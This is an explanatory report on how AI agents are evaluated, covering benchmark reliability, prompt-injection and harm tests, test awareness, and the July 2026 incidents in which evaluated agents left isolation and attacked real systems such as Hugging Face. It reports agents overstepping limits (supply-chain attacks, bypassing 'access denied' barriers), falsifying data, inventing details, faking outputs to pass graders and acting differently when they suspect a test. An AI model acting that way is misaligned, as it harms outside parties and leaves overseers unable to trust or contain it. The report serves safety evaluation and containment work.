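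In the first test of their project, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after forgetting where it had stored some login details. Writing the app cost $25 in model calls, and almost all of the remaining $975 went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which a grader that only checked whether the app was on sale would have missed.

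A single success like this is a useful warning. It shows that a capability exists, so app stores can prepare for large numbers of automated submissions before many people have such agents. A benchmark average can hide the capability, because an agent that fails most tasks may still do something new when given enough money and a little help. Close study also shows why an agent failed, which is how Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents wouldn't abandon a bad idea.

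One success doesn't show that an agent is reliable, and a few runs aren't enough to rank two agents. Wiedmann and colleagues found that chance accounted for more than half of the variation between runs on much shorter tasks.

Open-world evaluations are also expensive and hard to repeat. Kapoor and colleagues report costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, including about $20,000 for an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler. Experts have to read the results, and nobody can read all of a trace that may contain hundreds of millions of tokens. Apple's rules may change before the next test, and a later agent may find an account of the first test online. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did alone. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention and publishing traces and costs, so that outsiders can check a result even if they can't reproduce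 it.

### Using benchmarks to rank agents

Defenders of benchmarks reply that a score can show which agent is better and whether agents are improving, at far lower cost, even if it doesn't equal the share of real work an agent can do. At the $0.88 a task that Vals AI reported, one run of Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench costs about $78. The Remote Labor Index budgets up to $12,000 for the same model, excluding pay for human evaluators. METR says its maintainer study is no reason to stop comparing models on benchmarks, and Brand and Burnham expect progress on the benchmarks they reviewed to go along with real usefulness.

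The Center for AI Safety has direct evidence for this reply from an automatic judge it built for the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on four earlier agents, then applied it to two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Across all six, the judge's ranking was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, which a judge can notice only by opening the model itself. Both the agents and the automatic judge are poor at using 3D modeling software.

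METR's data give less reason to trust rankings. The table shows each model's time horizon on SWE-bench Verified, calculated first from the automatic grader's verdicts and then from the maintainers'.

| Model | Horizon by automatic grader | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
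| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Both columns put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last, mainly because maintainers disliked the quality of its code. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the middle rankings may not be meaningful. Still, GPT-5's large drop suggests that a benchmark can overrate a model whose weakness is something the grader doesn't check.

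Testing one agent on real work can show a buyer how much a benchmark overstates its ability, but applying the same correction to later agents is risky. The Remote Labor Index judge was accurate on average for the older agents, but its scores for the newer ones were two to three times too high, so buyers have to measure the correction again with each new generation of models. A company could do this fairly cheaply by using benchmarks to choose two or three candidates, then having its own staff review each one's work on about 30 recent jobs without knowing which agent did it.

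## What shared tests show about agent safety

An agent can finish a job and still do damage along the way, such as sending a customer's records to the wrong person. Safety tests check whether an agent can do serious harm, whether it does harm when someone asks it to or tricks it, and whether it does harm when nobody has asked. These are separate questions because an agent that could break into a company's network may refuse every request to do so, and an agent that refuses all such requests may still delete the wrong files on an ordinary job. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

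### Can the agent do harm?

*CyberGym* (2025) tests agents on a dangerous ability, triggering security flaws in software. Its 1,507 tasks are built from real flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs that input on the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program, and the agent passes if only the unrepaired one crashes.

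*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) objects that an input can pass by triggering a different defect, because a difference between the two versions doesn't identify the flaw that caused it. That is an error if the aim is to measure how well agents reproduce a given report, but it matters less to someone worried about attacks, because the agent has still found a real defect. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers more of the work, with 920 tasks in which agents have to find, trigger and repair a flaw. The projects have a median of about 613,000 lines of code.

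The strongest models can now do much more than crash a program. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the institute's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both Astra models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

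This is good evidence that the models can defeat some serious defences without help. It is weaker evidence about real companies, because Zero Energy had no human defenders and one important Windows protection was off. A fault in the network's router also gave the agents a better starting position than the institute intended. But a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could have improved the results, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it could never break into such a network.

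### Does it do harm when asked or attacked?

AgentHarm gives agents malicious requests that take several steps to carry out. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a registry of agent benchmarks, it measures how often an agent refuses and how well it completes the task once someone has got past its refusals. Both measures are needed because an agent that agrees to commit fraud but fails at the second step is less dangerous than one that finishes. In the original results, from 2024, leading models often complied even without a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to defeat refusals. Those results are a poor guide to current models, but the dataset is public and someone has built an AgentBeats judge agent for it.

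An agent with an honest user can also be attacked. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. AgentDojo, one of the SafeBench prize winners, tests agents against such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more recent results on 1,810 attacks from contests run by Gray Swan. With up to 15 attempts at a scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. The contests took place before Astra's release, so people who set out to attack Astra would probably do better.

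In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions. That still leaves an opening for a persistent attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ = 88%

### Does it do harm unprompted?

Berkeley RDI gave no scores for Pi-Bench, the AgentBeats competition's agent-safety benchmark, but τ³-bench, a customer-service benchmark, provides clearer evidence. Its standard grader checks whether the agent reached the requested outcome and met some safety requirements. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) listed the individual rules agents had to follow, such as checking that an order is eligible before cancelling it, and searched recorded runs for violations. It found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash (75%) and in 151 of 163 runs by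 Qwen3-30B-A3B (93%).

Those models are small, and a trivial breach counts the same as a serious one. The researchers are also proposing a system to insure against such violations, so they have some interest in finding many. Even so, their relabelling shows that the benchmark's standard result can miss most of the rule-breaking.

An agent may break a rule because it misunderstood it or because breaking it helps it reach a goal. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for the second reason by giving agents a performance target that is easier to reach if they ignore a constraint they understand. The forbidden actions in *PropensityBench* (2025) look harmless, so an agent can't pass just by avoiding anything that looks dangerous. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) tested for leaks of sensitive data in 12 ordinary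 tasks with no attacker. An agent might, for example, include more personal details in a message than the recipient needs.

The instructions in the harness can greatly change these results. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases. Giving it a policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut the rate to 8.0%. The same policy made little difference to Astra's rate, which went from 3.4% to 3.0%.

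### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose an agent causes harm with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An agent with that result could still fail up to about 1,000 times in 100,000 requests. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, which would cost about $550,000 at the HAL study's average of $1.84 per rollout.

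A small sample can easily miss a rare problem, as one of Astra's external tests shows. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and that Astra falsified data in 17 runs (0.17%). At that rate, a tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification.

Repeating the same few scenarios gives even less assurance. If 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and the scenario alone decides whether the agent misbehaves, the test gives only as much evidence as 30 independent runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5%, or 9,500 failures in 100,000 uses.

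The bound also applies only if later use resembles the test. In one test, OpenAI used the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit software flaws, and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Astra never attacked it. In another test, Astra met ordinary barriers such as "access denied" messages while doing office work, and tried to get around them in 19% of runs. Both tests concern whether an agent respects restrictions, but the first result would have predicted the second very poorly.

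Testers can reduce this problem by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex and had each model produce the next stretch of work, while another model simulated the tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks, or about 63 per 100,000, and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 tasks. Such an estimate is much more useful than a clean result on 300 artificial tasks. However, OpenAI's employees may not use agents as its customers do, and the monitor can make mistakes.

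### Agents that recognise a test

If an agent behaves well only when it notices a test, even a very large sample will make it look safer than it is. Recent models often mention in their written reasoning that they might be being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

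Agents can pick up clues from the test environment. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a sandboxed OpenClaw agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. The institute had taken steps to prevent this.

A model that recognises a test may be more careful because it expects to be graded, or less careful because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model showed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all cases. Test awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result.

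Agents might recognize a test and behave differently without mentioning it in their written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and can do more without writing any reasoning. Instead of relying on what agents write, testers could better check for this by running the same task in a crude simulation and in a realistic one. If the agent misbehaves more in the realistic version, its clean record in the crude one is misleading.

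### Safety scores that follow capability

A higher safety score may only mean that an agent makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 11 agents with accuracy between 44.6% and 83.1% and safety scores between 0.87 and 1.00. The correlation between accuracy and safety is about 0.9, so accuracy accounts for about 80% of the variation in safety scores. Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, which includes the faulty tasks, shows the same pattern.

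Part of this link comes from the benchmark's design. An agent that misreads the refund policy breaks a rule and also leaves the wrong entry in the database, so one mistake lowers both scores.

The safety score combines how often agents comply with how serious their violations are. The published figures fit the formula

safety = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − h)

where c is the compliance score and h is higher when violations are milder. Compliance rises with accuracy, from 0.78 for the least accurate agent to 0.98 for the most accurate. But h has almost no correlation with accuracy (about 0.07), and the second most accurate agent has the lowest h of all, at 0.25. The better agents broke rules less often, but their violations were no milder. The evidence on severity is thin, because the best agents committed so few violations that one or two could determine h.

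A developer could therefore present ordinary progress as progress on safety. It is fairer to compare agents of similar accuracy. One agent in the Princeton table scored 0.95 for safety with an accuracy of 59.2%, while two agents with accuracy above 72% scored 0.93. The less accurate agent may have been more cautious than expected from its general ability, though the gap is small.

In other tests, ability and safety don't rise together. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on websites, phones and robot control. The best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint, and strong performance often came with severe violations. On AgentHarm, agents that are better at completing tasks do more harm once someone has bypassed their refusals. A single average over tests like these would hide how much of the score came from ability and how much from restraint.

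### The evaluation incidents of July 2026

Tests of dangerous abilities can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach and that OpenAI later confirmed where the agents had come from.

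METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the agents' misbehavior partly to the benchmark. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task, in which the listed flaw couldn't be used to attack the target. ExploitGym's developers had included such tasks by accident. The attack on Hugging Face then grew out of the agents' efforts to understand the grader. Impossible tasks lower scores in ordinary coding benchmarks, but in a security test they can also give a capable agent a reason to look for targets elsewhere.

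Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free model credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had about 1,300 very long traces, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they warn that the agents were often unreliable. The main events are well documented, but the investigators could have missed smaller ones.

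Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own security tests. An outside company's test environment was misconfigured and had been left connected to the internet.

UK AISI found its own case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't give a reliable failure rate, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer refused it, and the institute found no resulting harm.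 On 4 August, Axios reported that a second independent tester had found such incidents.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, finds the outcome entirely unsurprising in those conditions. The set-up clearly contributed, and some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. But UK AISI reports that agents went beyond what was permitted even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

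New containment rules followed:

- UK AISI now requires a reason for each decision to allow internet access. It is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run, and it checks that each task has a solution by the intended route.
- OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and monitors all work in which its Astra models use tools, with people on call who can stop it. New models must pass alignment tests before staff can use them internally. OpenAI paused work that didn't yet meet the rules.

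The institute advises that containment shouldn't depend on an agent choosing to respect its limits. Asking for good behaviour in the prompt can still help, but only as an extra protection.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated evaluation

UK AISI also used these incidents to design a new test, described in its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Agents faced a hard security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Language models simulated everything the agents interacted with, so the agents could not reach any real system. The institute switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

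Nobody asked the agents to attack anything outside the challenge, but Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which corrupts software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had appeared to be the safer model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
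| OpenAI: tried to get around a barrier in office work | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: unintended outcome in a simulated workplace, with approval policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| UK AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Skill may explain some of the reversal, because a less capable agent can attempt an attack and fail to complete it. Astra's training may also have taught it to leave test infrastructure alone, but not other people's software. Neither set of tests shows that one model is safer than the other in general. A buyer would need to know which set of tests was closer to the intended use.

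The wording of the task had a very large effect. In an earlier round of the institute's test, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions are therefore an easy and effective precaution, but at that rate there would still be about 400 attacks in 100,000 similar runs.

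Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. A benchmark that gave credit for asking would have ranked Astra the most careful of the three models, even though it completed the most attacks.

The main doubt is whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. Its reasoning often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes pointed to real errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about real use. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits, so an agent's belief that a target is fake offers little protection. The institute also notes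 that a test based on past incidents may miss kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

### Open benchmarks and dangerous tasks

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all have security specialists, yet their tests still reached real targets. A student who downloads a security benchmark probably has no one watching the network. Hosted models usually have filters that block attacks, but people who run an open model on their own machines can run it without them. UK AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, by about the start of 2027 anyone with enough computing power will be able to run agents as capable as those in the July incidents.

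Developers of security benchmarks should therefore build containment into the package. On AgentBeats, cutting off all network access would stop the test, since the subject agent has to reach the judge agent and often a hosted model. The package could allow those connections and block everything else, and the judge agent could start the test only after confirming that the block works. Developers should also remove impossible tasks before release.

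The tasks themselves are a danger even when agents are contained. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in their work on open-world evaluation that people can use a task with an automatic grader to train a model as well as to test one. Publishing a thousand well-graded attack tasks therefore gives everyone a way to train better attackers. Publishing agents' traces poses a more direct risk, because agents working on CyberGym have found flaws that nobody had reported, and their traces could reveal those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

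But secret tasks are harder to check, and checking matters more here because impossible tasks helped to start the attack on Hugging Face. Restrictions would also hinder defenders, who could use the repair tasks in *CyberGym-E2E* to develop tools that fix flaws faster.

The decision to publish a task should depend on how much it adds to what an attacker can already get. Most of the software vulnerabilities in CyberGym are old and have public patches, so hiding their descriptions would achieve little, but developers have good reason to withhold working exploits and any newly found vulnerabilities. AgentHarm's requests can stay public, because describing a fraud is much easier than carrying one out. Realistic company networks and tasks based on unpatched vulnerabilities should go only to researchers who can show they have secure facilities.

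Someone other than the benchmark's owner should decide who gets access to restricted tasks, or the owner could use safety as an excuse to shut out critics. A national AI institute could do this for benchmarks it didn't build, and could also arrange outside audits of the tasks. Once maintainers have fixed a flaw and users have had time to update, the owner could release the task, so most restrictions would last months instead of years.
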